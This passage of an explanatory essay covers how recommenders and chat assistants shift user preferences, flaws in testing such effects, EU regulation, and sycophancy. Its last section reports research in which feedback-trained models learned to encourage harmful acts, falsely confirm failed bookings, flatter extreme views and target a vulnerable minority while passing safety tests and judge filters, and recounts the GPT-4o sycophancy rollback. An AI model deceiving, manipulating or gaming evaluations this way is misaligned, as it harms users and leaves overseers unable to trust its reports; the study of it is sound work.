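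Unlike an ordinary distance, the distance measure can be negative. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This happens whenever people choose things that would have suited their old preferences better than their new ones. The measure can also be zero after a large shift. If a user's preference moves from 60 to 120 degrees and they pick an item at 90, the item is worth 0.87 under either preference, so the measure registers no change. It penalises choosing things that are worth less under the safe preferences, so a change in preference counts only if it leads to such choices.

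A real firm would not know the true rules by which preferences change, so the researchers repeated the exercise with learned rules. The penalised recommender again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model's estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right, at 15.15, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true value. The estimates therefore ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was. A firm might choose well if it used the method to compare policies, but it might approve a manipulative policy if it accepted any that scored above a fixed threshold.

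Whether manipulating users benefits real platforms is a separate question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live recommender whose designers assumed that its recommendations change users over time. One change to its training raised watch time by 0.85%, and another led it to nominate far more videos from outside the usual top ranks. According to the survey, nobody isolated the effect of planning ahead, so these gains are not evidence that the system benefited from changing what people like.

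### A baseline that moves

The penalty can only be as good as the baseline it measures shifts against, and using initial preferences as the baseline is a poor choice because it penalises growth. If Marta learns to enjoy Korean cooking, or loses interest in videos that make her miserable, a recommender that helped her gets the same penalty as one that made her worse off. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. They included it as one of several imperfect measures, hoping that a policy that does well on all of them is unlikely to be terrible.

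The random feed allows for change, but it isn't the same as having no recommender. Without the app, Marta would not watch random videos; she might cook, read or talk to her flatmates. A random draw from a real catalogue also favours whoever uploads the most, who may be a spammer. In the simulation, the random feed itself moved people about 50 degrees, from 130 towards 80, and the method treats that movement as natural.

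The catalogue also depends on past recommendations. In the simulation, it contained every type of item in equal amounts and never changed. On a real platform, creators have already adapted to the ranking, so even a random feed contains items made to suit it. In the earlier example of creators who switch to outrage, a random feed would go from 10% outrage to 34% in three months. If every creator switched, the random and ranked feeds would both contain only outrage, and the distance between them would be zero however much the audience had changed.

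A firm could try to correct the baseline by drawing random items from the catalogue as it was before the ranking change. This would remove the creators' response to that change, but not their responses to earlier ones. An old catalogue also lacks items about things people have legitimately become interested in since, such as a new sport or an election. To avoid both problems, the firm would have to estimate what creators would have made by now under a different ranking, which is much harder than estimating what one user would have watched.

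### Indirect effects that the method misses

The simulation runs one user at a time against a fixed policy and a fixed catalogue, so it can estimate first-order effects but leaves out most second-order effects and all third-order ones.

Creators are the largest omission. Adding them would require a model of what they make under each possible policy. Theory can supply one, as in the creator game, but learning one from data is difficult because a platform with ten million users has ten million user histories but only one catalogue. Each change in ranking adds one example of how creators respond, and other events confound it. A firm could get more examples by trying different rankings in countries whose creators and audiences barely overlap and watching the results for months, but it would then be deploying the policies it had hoped to test in simulation.

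Users also influence one another. If workout videos change Marta and she then talks her sister into exercising, a model that treats users separately attributes the sister's new taste to the sister's own feed or leaves it unexplained. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who are connected in a social network and who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing opinions. These users can resist because the model assumes that opinions drift back once people consume less of the recommended material. The follow lists on X give reason to doubt that opinions always drift back. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users could not resist, because they had to pick something from every slate and could not leave. To include social influence, a firm would need data on who affects whom and would have to randomise whole groups of friends instead of individuals.

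The simulation also leaves out retraining. The simulated policy responds to each user's history, but its parameters stay fixed. A real policy could pass the test and then change during retraining so that it would fail. To catch this, the firm would have to simulate retraining or repeat the test for every new version.

The choice rule also assumes that a pick reflects what the user values at that moment, whichever policy made the offer. Strategic users like those Cen and colleagues describe break this assumption. If Marta skips a workout only to steer the app, the network will lower its estimate of how much she likes workouts. To account for her strategy, the model would have to include her beliefs about the recommender, which may change whenever the policy does.

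Comparing the new policy with the random feed doesn't reveal these omissions, since creators' responses, for example, affect both. The method is best suited to comparing two policies over a short period, before anyone else has had time to respond. It leaves out changes in newsrooms, politics or law because the model doesn't represent them.

### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

A firm could estimate a preference shift perfectly and still not know whether to prevent it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the idea of penalising unnatural shifts promising but its execution lacking, and write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". The penalty does not distinguish users who are glad of the change a recommender makes in them from users who resent it, and neither does any other method that considers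 only what caused the change.

They argue that only a person's meta-preferences, her preferences about what to like, can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. She may enjoy a guilty pleasure and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, while one that kept his tastes the same might leave him stuck with a dislike he wants to lose. The 2022 penalty would favour the second recommender.

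People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to develop a taste for opera by going to performances, but object if an app had cultivated that taste over months without her permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user could ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether this matches how she sees herself.

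They argue that meta-preferences make a better standard because these are more stable. A burger restaurant across the road may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. But they admit that a recommender could be used to change people's meta-preferences and then shift their preferences with apparent consent. They don't know how easy this would be and leave it for further research. A recommender could also have this effect unintentionally. If Marta watches hundreds of videos in which lean people describe discipline as a virtue, she may come to want to be someone who loves exercise, and would then approve of every workout the app showed her.

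Asking about meta-preferences may also create them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering questions, so the wording or order of the questions affected their answers. They conclude that asking about a preference influences how it forms. For example, people may say yes to "Would you like to enjoy exercise more?" because yes is the respectable answer, and a firm that sells gym memberships would have a financial incentive to ask.

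Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Marta may welcome her new taste for workouts, but she can't consent for the cook who loses viewers or for other users whose feeds change when the model retrains on her behaviour. Meta-preferences can help judge a first-order effect, but many second-order effects fall on people who haven't been asked for their consent.

### Whose preferences should count

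*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) illustrates the underlying question with the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant must then either override her present wishes or break a promise to her earlier self.

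The paper's framework describes a person by her state of mind, which can change and which the system can influence. Each state has its own way of scoring what the system does. Unless one policy is best by all of these scores, the designer has to decide which states' scores count. The paper compares eight ways of doing so and finds a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
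|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Ignores her earlier objections entirely |
| Initial | Those she started with | Can lock her into them |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | No credit for improving on them; can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, but they must develop as they would without the system | May permit little except doing nothing |
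| Myopic | Her current ones, one step at a time | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

The fourth row is a criticism of the 2022 baseline. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He won't pursue this on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so pushing him into poetry and keeping him there scores well under his natural preferences, as it does under his initial ones. The 2022 objective also has a third term, his current engagement, which would lower the policy's score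 because he is miserable. Whether this outweighs the other two terms depends on how strongly he originally wanted to be a poet.

The last objective, ParetoUD, considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning they are at least as good as having no system according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. From these, it picks a policy that none of the others improves on for one set of preferences without being worse for another.

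Suppose, for instance, that Marta could remain a soup lover or become a workout lover, and that the two versions of her rate the app's options as follows, compared with having no app:

| Option | Soup-loving Marta | Workout-loving Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly workouts | −2 | +6 |
| Mostly soup | +3 | −1 |
| A mixture | +1 | +2 |
| No app | 0 | 0 |

One version of Marta would rather have no app than mostly workouts, and the other would rather have no app than mostly soup. ParetoUD therefore selects the mixture, even though "mostly workouts" has the highest total. The rule allows influence as long as neither version of her would rather have no app. If the mixture were unavailable, the only acceptable option would be no app. Doing nothing is also the only acceptable policy in the paper's example of Bob, who hates conspiracy videos until one converts him.

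No formula can settle such cases, because very different situations can produce the same numbers. Someone who hated her first month of exercise and has loved it since might give it the same ratings that Bob gives conspiracy videos. Most people would want a system to leave Bob alone but might well want it to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be so cautious that a system may be useless or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

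Their framework compares every policy with one of doing nothing, and they concede that it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. They also suggest that the framework could include meta-preferences by letting a person score the change from one state of mind to another, and that it could describe a whole society's changing preferences instead of one person's. The second extension would be needed for indirect effects, but it makes caution more restrictive, because hardly any ranking change would pass if every possible version of every user, creator and newspaper reader could veto it.

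All of these objectives assume that satisfying some version of a person's preferences is good for her. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) dispute the grounds for this assumption in recommender research. People usually justify recommenders by saying that they estimate preferences and make users better off by satisfying them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research and philosophy have contradicted.

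Their objection applies to all three terms of the 2022 score, since each values items using preferences that a network inferred from choices. The man who watches videos until two every morning may simply be bad at stopping. If he already did so when the logs began, his viewing counts under the choice rule as an initial preference for late-night videos. The penalty then protects that preference, and a recommender that helped him get some sleep would score worse.

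Kanwal and Tran would replace the single set of preferences with several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and sense of identity to lasting values. They want designers to regulate how these layers develop so that, for example, a person's values stay coherent and she would endorse the changes on reflection. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often with wide approval, so avoiding influence is not always the right standard. With layers, a designer could say that the man's late nights satisfy a want but defeat a goal. But his clicks would look the same as before, so the firm would need other evidence of his goals.

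## Measuring indirect effects, and the legal duty to assess them

A firm usually A/B tests a new ranking on a small random share of its users before launching it to everyone. If those users' satisfaction is 2% higher than the control group's, the firm expects a rise of about 2% at full launch.

That expectation depends on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it. A trial of headache pills usually satisfies both, because one patient's pill has no effect on other patients and contains the same drug however many people take it. A recommender can violate both parts because the people in a test share a platform with everyone else.

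### How the groups affect each other

The two versions often learn from the same pool of data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias", because each version's performance depends partly on data the other collected. Suppose the new version shows people many unfamiliar videos, and the resulting data show that soup viewers like pottery. The old version learns from the same data and starts recommending pottery too. The control group then no longer shows how the old version would perform by itself.

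Both groups also watch videos by the same creators. This was a problem for Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users, when it built a system that finds 200 viewers for each new video. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) explains that a test splitting only the users could not measure the system's effect on creators.

Splitting only the creators causes a different problem, because they compete for the same viewers. Suppose a firm boosts half of its creators, and each gains ten views at the expense of a creator in the other half. The boost looks very effective because the two halves end up an average of 20 views per creator apart, but nobody would gain views if the firm boosted everyone.

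Users also influence one another. If Marta's new feed gets her into exercise and she talks her sister, who is in the control group, into it, her sister will start watching workouts too. The difference between the groups then understates the new feed's effect. A small test also undervalues features that people use together, such as a button for sharing videos with friends who also have it.

### A test with the wrong sign

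Suppose an app's users rate their satisfaction at 100 on average. The firm tests a new ranking on 1% of them, and their satisfaction rises by 2%, to 102. Creators don't react, because 99% of their audience still has the old ranking. The firm then launches the new ranking for everyone. Over the next few months creators adapt to it, for example with angrier titles and longer introductions, and the worse videos lower satisfaction by 3% under either ranking. Satisfaction ends up at 102 × 0.97, or about 98.9, so the launch has lowered it by about 1%, although the test showed a gain of 2%.

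| Comparison | Old ranking | New ranking | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users | 100 | 102 | +2% |
| Test on 50% of users, with creators adapting half as much | 98.5 | 100.5 | +2% |
| Full launch, with 1% of users kept on the old ranking | 97 | 98.9 | +2% |
| All users before the launch and after it | 100 | 98.9 | −1% |

Running a larger test or keeping a few users on the old ranking after the launch doesn't help, because users on both rankings see the changed videos, as in the earlier outrage example. The firm correctly learns that the new ranking is 2% better for any given set of videos, but the launch also changes the videos.

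Only the comparison over time gives the correct sign, but it would also pick up the effects of a school holiday or a rival's new app. If the firm suspected a problem and restored the old ranking, satisfaction would at first fall further, to 97, before creators adapted back to it. The firm might well conclude from this that the new ranking had been better.

### Separate models and data

A firm can stop two versions from learning from each other by training each one only on data from its own group. But each version then has less data than it would have at full launch, and this may hurt one version more than the other.

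Suppose a firm wants to know whether to stop exploring, that is, to stop showing people unfamiliar videos to learn what they like. Exploration lowers each user's satisfaction by 3 points, because users dislike many of the unfamiliar videos. What the recommender learns adds 6 points if the firm explores with all users and 3 points if it explores with half. Satisfaction would therefore be 103 if the firm explored with everyone and 100 if it explored with nobody, so stopping would lower satisfaction by 3 points. The firm tests this by exploring with half of its users and not with the other half.

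| Design | Users who explore | Users who don't | Estimated effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| Separate data | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole clusters of similar users | 102.4 | 100.6 | −1.8 |
| True values at full launch | 103 | 100 | −3 |

With shared data, users of the version that doesn't explore benefit from the other users' discoveries without watching any duds, so the test's estimate has the wrong sign. Separate data prevent this, but the exploring version then learns from only half as many people as it would after launch, so the firm sees no difference. In the third design, the firm assigns clusters of people with similar tastes to one version or the other. The figures assume that 80% of what a recommender learns about a user comes from her own cluster. The example follows a simple model by Brennan and colleagues, who show that the best design depends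 on how well the clusters capture who learns from whom.

They also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items and compared pairs of algorithms under each design. In the worst cases, shared data made an algorithm's take-up rate (how often users accepted its recommendations) look nearly ten times its true value. Separate data reduced the errors, and splitting the items as well as the users reduced them most. Clustering reduced them least, but it did not introduce a new error in the opposite direction, as the other two designs sometimes did.

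A firm can also correct the error in training instead of in the design. Both versions train on all the data, but the firm gives less weight to data that a version would probably not have collected itself. To set these weights, the firm has to estimate how likely each version was to make each recommendation, which Brennan and colleagues say may be difficult in practice.

### Separate creators

The firm whose creators adapted needs to split its creators, not just its training data, so that treated viewers see only treated creators and control viewers see only control creators. Treated creators then have a reason to adapt, and control viewers don't see the videos they make in response.

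When the two groups in an experiment share a resource, the resulting bias can be larger than the effect a firm is trying to measure. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work on LinkedIn in which both groups drew on the same budgets. When researchers split the budgets between the groups, they found that the ordinary design, with shared budgets, had a bias of up to 230% of the effect. If the true effect were +1%, a bias of that size could produce a measured effect of +3.3% or −1.3%.

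Shen and colleagues, who work at Snap, measured what the two-sided design itself costs. They gave every group the same ranking and varied only how many creators each group could see. The restriction applied to exploration content, meaning new posts that are still collecting their first reactions. One group of viewers saw such posts from 70% of creators and another from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on them and watched 19.0% fewer to the end. In a smaller test with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. Since the ranking was identical throughout, the design must have caused the losses. (Engagement with established posts rose slightly, and the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.)

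The researchers' explanation is that a viewer's best match out of a thousand posts is usually better than her best match out of a hundred. If exceptionally good matches are rare but not too rare, the loss from keeping a share p of the catalogue is about

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a larger α means that very good matches are rarer. For viewing time, Shen and colleagues estimate α at 14.9. Going from 70% of creators to 10% keeps a seventh of the catalogue, which gives a loss of about 12%. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so a firm could not grow out of the problem. Their data can't confirm that match quality follows this pattern. But under the main alternative they consider, a pool a hundred times as large would reduce the loss by only about a tenth.

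In a real test, both groups have an equally reduced catalogue, so most of the loss cancels out when the firm compares them. But the firm still measures its new ranking on an app with fewer videos than the one it will launch on. To keep the loss in viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of all viewers and creators, so the firm could run only one test at a time. No test with two groups can keep the loss in videos watched to the end below 5%.

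The Snap experiment also measured creators' behaviour, which is rare. When the share of viewers who could see a creator's new posts fell from 70% to 10%, creators received 32.1% less viewing time on those posts and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the smaller test, they received 46.3% less viewing time and submitted 3.6% fewer posts. So some creators post less during a test when their audience shrinks. It would probably take longer to find out whether they also change what they post. Creators are also viewers, so a treated creator can copy a format she has seen elsewhere.

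*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes an experimental design for search that randomises both searches and items, and changes which items get priority in the results. But it assumes that users barely influence one another, so it would miss any influence between Marta and her sister.

### Countries and alternating periods

If a firm assigns whole countries to one version or the other, it can keep most viewers in the same group as the creators they watch and the friends they talk to. Brennan and colleagues analysed a test of this kind on a large recommender, in which about a quarter of the experiment received more recently published content. Control countries whose tastes overlapped with those of treated countries also watched more of this content, probably because the recommender had learned from treated users which new items were good. Treated countries showed no such pattern, which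 fits with useful data flowing mainly from treated to control countries.

This is evidence of leakage in a working system, though the researchers acknowledge that comparing countries before and during a test is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might also have reacted to the same film or football tournament.

The main drawback of this design is imprecision. A firm that assigns 40 countries has only 40 units to compare, even if a billion people live in them, and one election can distort the result. People also watch videos from other countries. A ranking change in Austria gives German creators little reason to adapt, so the test would miss most of their eventual response.

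Another option, the switchback, alternates all users between the new version and the old one for set periods. The two versions never compete at the same time, and the firm doesn't have to divide the catalogue. But changes from one period carry over into the next. That may be acceptable when a delivery firm is measuring how prices affect tonight's orders. It works badly for lasting preference shifts, because the firm would need to wait for them to disappear before each switch, and after the algorithm was turned off on X, people still followed the accounts they had added while it was on.

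### Holdouts, follow-up and simulation

A long-term holdout is a group of users whom the firm keeps on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It misses changes that reach both groups through creators, but it can detect slow changes in users. If workout videos shift Marta's tastes a little every week, the gap between her and similar people in the holdout grows. The firm has to maintain both versions, and the holdout users go without improvements. Unless the firm also separates the training data, the old version gradually learns from users of the new one.

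Follow-up after a measure ends is cheaper, because the firm only has to keep collecting data. Follow-up showed that the Chinese platform's sleep reminders had raised night use for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that platforms should treat such measures as training signals for the recommender and judge them over long periods. The difficulty is that people leave during follow-up, perhaps at different rates in the two groups, and a firm that runs many tests will soon put the same users into another one.

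A firm can simulate a full launch, including the responses of every creator and user, and compare the result with what users would have wanted without the launch. But the firm has to specify those responses, and if it knew how creators would respond, it would not need the test. A sensible use of simulation is to work the wrong-sign example backwards and calculate how large a loss from creators' reactions would cancel a measured gain. A 2% gain would be cancelled by a loss of just under 2%. If creators' reactions to an earlier ranking change caused larger losses than that, the firm has a reason to launch in a few countries first.

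Shen and colleagues advise using an ordinary one-sided test only as a last resort, and then only to infer the direction of an effect from what is known about its mechanism. Even the inferred direction can be wrong when creators adapt.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, large platforms have to look for some of these effects whether or not they want to. The Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, but it places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these very large services must identify, analyse and assess "systemic risks" that arise from how their services are designed and used. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, describes this as a legal term of art. The Act lists the risks in four groups:

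- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 34 specifically requires platforms to consider how their recommenders influence these risks. The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies a service that it falls under these rules, and later ones are due at least once a year. Platforms must also do an assessment before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

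Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have found, and gives testing and adapting the recommender as an example. Article 38 requires them to offer an option without profiling for every recommender they use. Independent auditors check compliance each year, and platforms must publish their assessments and the audits.

The Act does not mention induced preference shifts or retraining loops, but Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual harm and is not limited to direct effects. When political parties tell a platform that its ranking pushes them towards attacks, as they told Facebook, the effect on civic discourse is at least foreseeable. The timing of assessments makes such effects hard to measure. A small test before launch can't show how creators will respond, because they have not yet adapted. By the next annual assessment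 they have, and users in every control group see the content that results.

Article 38 has a similar limit. A user who turns off profiling no longer gets a feed built around her history, but she still chooses from videos that creators made for everyone else's feed.

### TikTok's assessment and the Commission's objections

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok addresses a loop between its recommender and its users. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even if no single video breaks its rules. TikTok calls this "concentrated content" and uses "dispersion models" to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row.

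TikTok rated this risk together with several others, including dangerous challenges and overuse, as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. Isola objects that the evidence for the improvement doesn't measure the problem. Part of that evidence is TikTok's removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that are allowed to stay, so removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates.

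TikTok reported how many people adopted the tools that users operate themselves, but not what effect those tools had. This matters because a platform that counted only how many people received the sleep reminders would have called that campaign a success, even though night use went up.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or addressed the "rabbit hole" risk. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the simplest form of the loop, in which the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. In February the Commission had already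 objected to TikTok's "addictive design", which included its personalised recommender.

The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's finding that the recommender gives more weight to how long people watch than to their clicks on "not interested". The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok can now respond. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

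These changes would also have indirect effects. Viewing time is hard to interpret, as the man who watches until two every morning shows, so there is a good case for giving it less weight. But once button presses determine what people see, users will press strategically, and creators will ask for whichever press counts most. If the feed limits videos about sadness, some creators may move to material just outside the category, as conspiracy channels may have done on YouTube. Regular testing would detect these responses only if the tests ran long enough for creators to adapt.

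Commission actions have so far led to few penalties. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings under the Act and fines against Temu, AliExpress and X. A case against Meta, partly over personalised recommendations, is still open. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). That case concerned illegal products, but it shows that a company can be fined for a poor assessment alone.

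Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and rejected its argument against site-wide age checks. They add that the assessments and audits measure firms against the risks named in the Act and do not establish whether users are safe. Child protection dominates the reports published by the start of December 2026, and age checks are also much easier to audit than changes in what millions of people want.

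### Behaviour and preferences in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban also applies if the distortion is an effect of the technique but not its objective.

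The ban is worded in terms of behaviour, probably because a regulator has to prove that the technique led to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and that the decision led to harm. A preference doesn't leave the kind of dated record that a purchase or a vote does.

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that it should cover preferences as well as behaviour. They reasoned that preferences and behaviour cause each other, so a law that protects only behaviour leaves a gap. A system could change what someone likes today without any visible effect, and the harmful behaviour might follow much later, when it would look like the person's own choice. They proposed an express ban on systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the word "behaviour".

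Suppose a feed makes a man fond of gambling videos over the course of a year, and he opens a betting account the next year. Under the Act, a regulator would have to connect his betting to techniques used many months earlier. The proposed wording would close this gap in the law by making the change in his tastes enough. But the regulator would still have to show what he would have liked without the feed, which is as hard for a regulator to establish as it is for a firm.

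It would also have to define "purposefully" for software. Franklin and colleagues adopt a definition based on behaviour, in which a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and benefits from it. A recommender that learned to show left-wing users right-wing posts so that they would click more later might meet this test, though it is debatable whether trial and error amounts to prediction. A myopic recommender would not meet it, however much it changed people, because it predicts only the next response.

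They favour a broad definition of "subliminal", covering influence that changes a person's values or beliefs in ways she is unlikely to notice. They also require that the technique significantly reduce her ability to act on her own values, because many ordinary feeds would fit the broad definition alone. Under either wording, the ban would probably not cover an accurate recommender that radicalises someone only because the videos he likes best happen to be radicalising. A very large platform using such a recommender would still have to assess the risk under Article 34.

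## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, writes its own answers, whereas a recommender picks from videos and posts that people have made. The assistant uses a language model, software that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. Developers then refine the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or other software score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many of the scores come from paid annotators, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports growing interest in using customers' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These reactions cost the firm nothing, and users tend to stay with a model that pleases them.

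Training a chat assistant on its users' reactions creates the same retraining loop as in a feed. Suppose Marta misses her sister's birthday dinner for a training session and asks an assistant whether she should apologise. She clicks thumbs-up if it says her sister is overreacting, and closes the window if it tells her to call her sister. The next version will be a little more likely to take her side. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users or flatter them "sycophancy". After a few months of agreeable answers, Marta may be surer of herself in every quarrel and less willing to hear criticism. Her ratings then favour agreement even more than before, and help train the version after that.

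The loop can run faster than a feed's because it doesn't depend on outside creators. If viewers like hearing that they are right, a recommender can only show them flattering videos that already exist, and creators may take months to make more. An assistant can write flattery about Marta's own quarrel seconds after she describes it. Marta also explains her situation in words, which can reveal much more about her than a viewing record does. Outsiders are less likely to notice a pattern, because usually nobody else reads the answers she gets, whereas anyone can watch a video from her feed.

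### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested how far training on users' ratings can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on the ratings, and they repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They set up four kinds of conversation:

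- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to report a successful booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
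- In political conversations, users liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Unlike in the recommender simulations, a short horizon did not protect against them, because the assistant was rewarded for bad advice at the next rating.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by assuming that only some users would reward bad advice. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. Training favours this because it earns the highest total score. Suppose that 98 of 100 users give +1 to sound advice and −1 to encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice scores 98 − 2 = 96, and encouraging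 everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can score 100 by encouraging only the two who like it.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. If a model gives harmful answers to only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations will find one on average, and may find none. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the models they trained. The scores often hardly changed, even for models that treated all users badly, and did not change at all when 2% of users were open to manipulation.

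### Remedies that hid the behaviour

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly decreased. But its scores on the standard safety tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that gave the judge written principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most obvious harm, yet the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the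 judge let through.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who decide to stay home may never learn that the booking tool failed, whereas those given a false confirmation will find out by the time they reach the airport.

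The experiments all used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The results show that training can produce an assistant that finds and exploits such users, but not how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice conversations unrealistic, but argue that the exact number matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority of such users is enough for the behaviour to emerge. Gemma 2 models, which belong to another family, learned similar behaviour, so it wasn't peculiar to one model.

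The study also provides little evidence about lasting changes in preferences. In the therapy conversations, for instance, users already wanted to do something harmful. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps, where a model might gain more approval by changing the user first, but the training was too unstable to show more harm than in the shorter conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

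In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

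The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback and the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse because people can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

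OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results with users.

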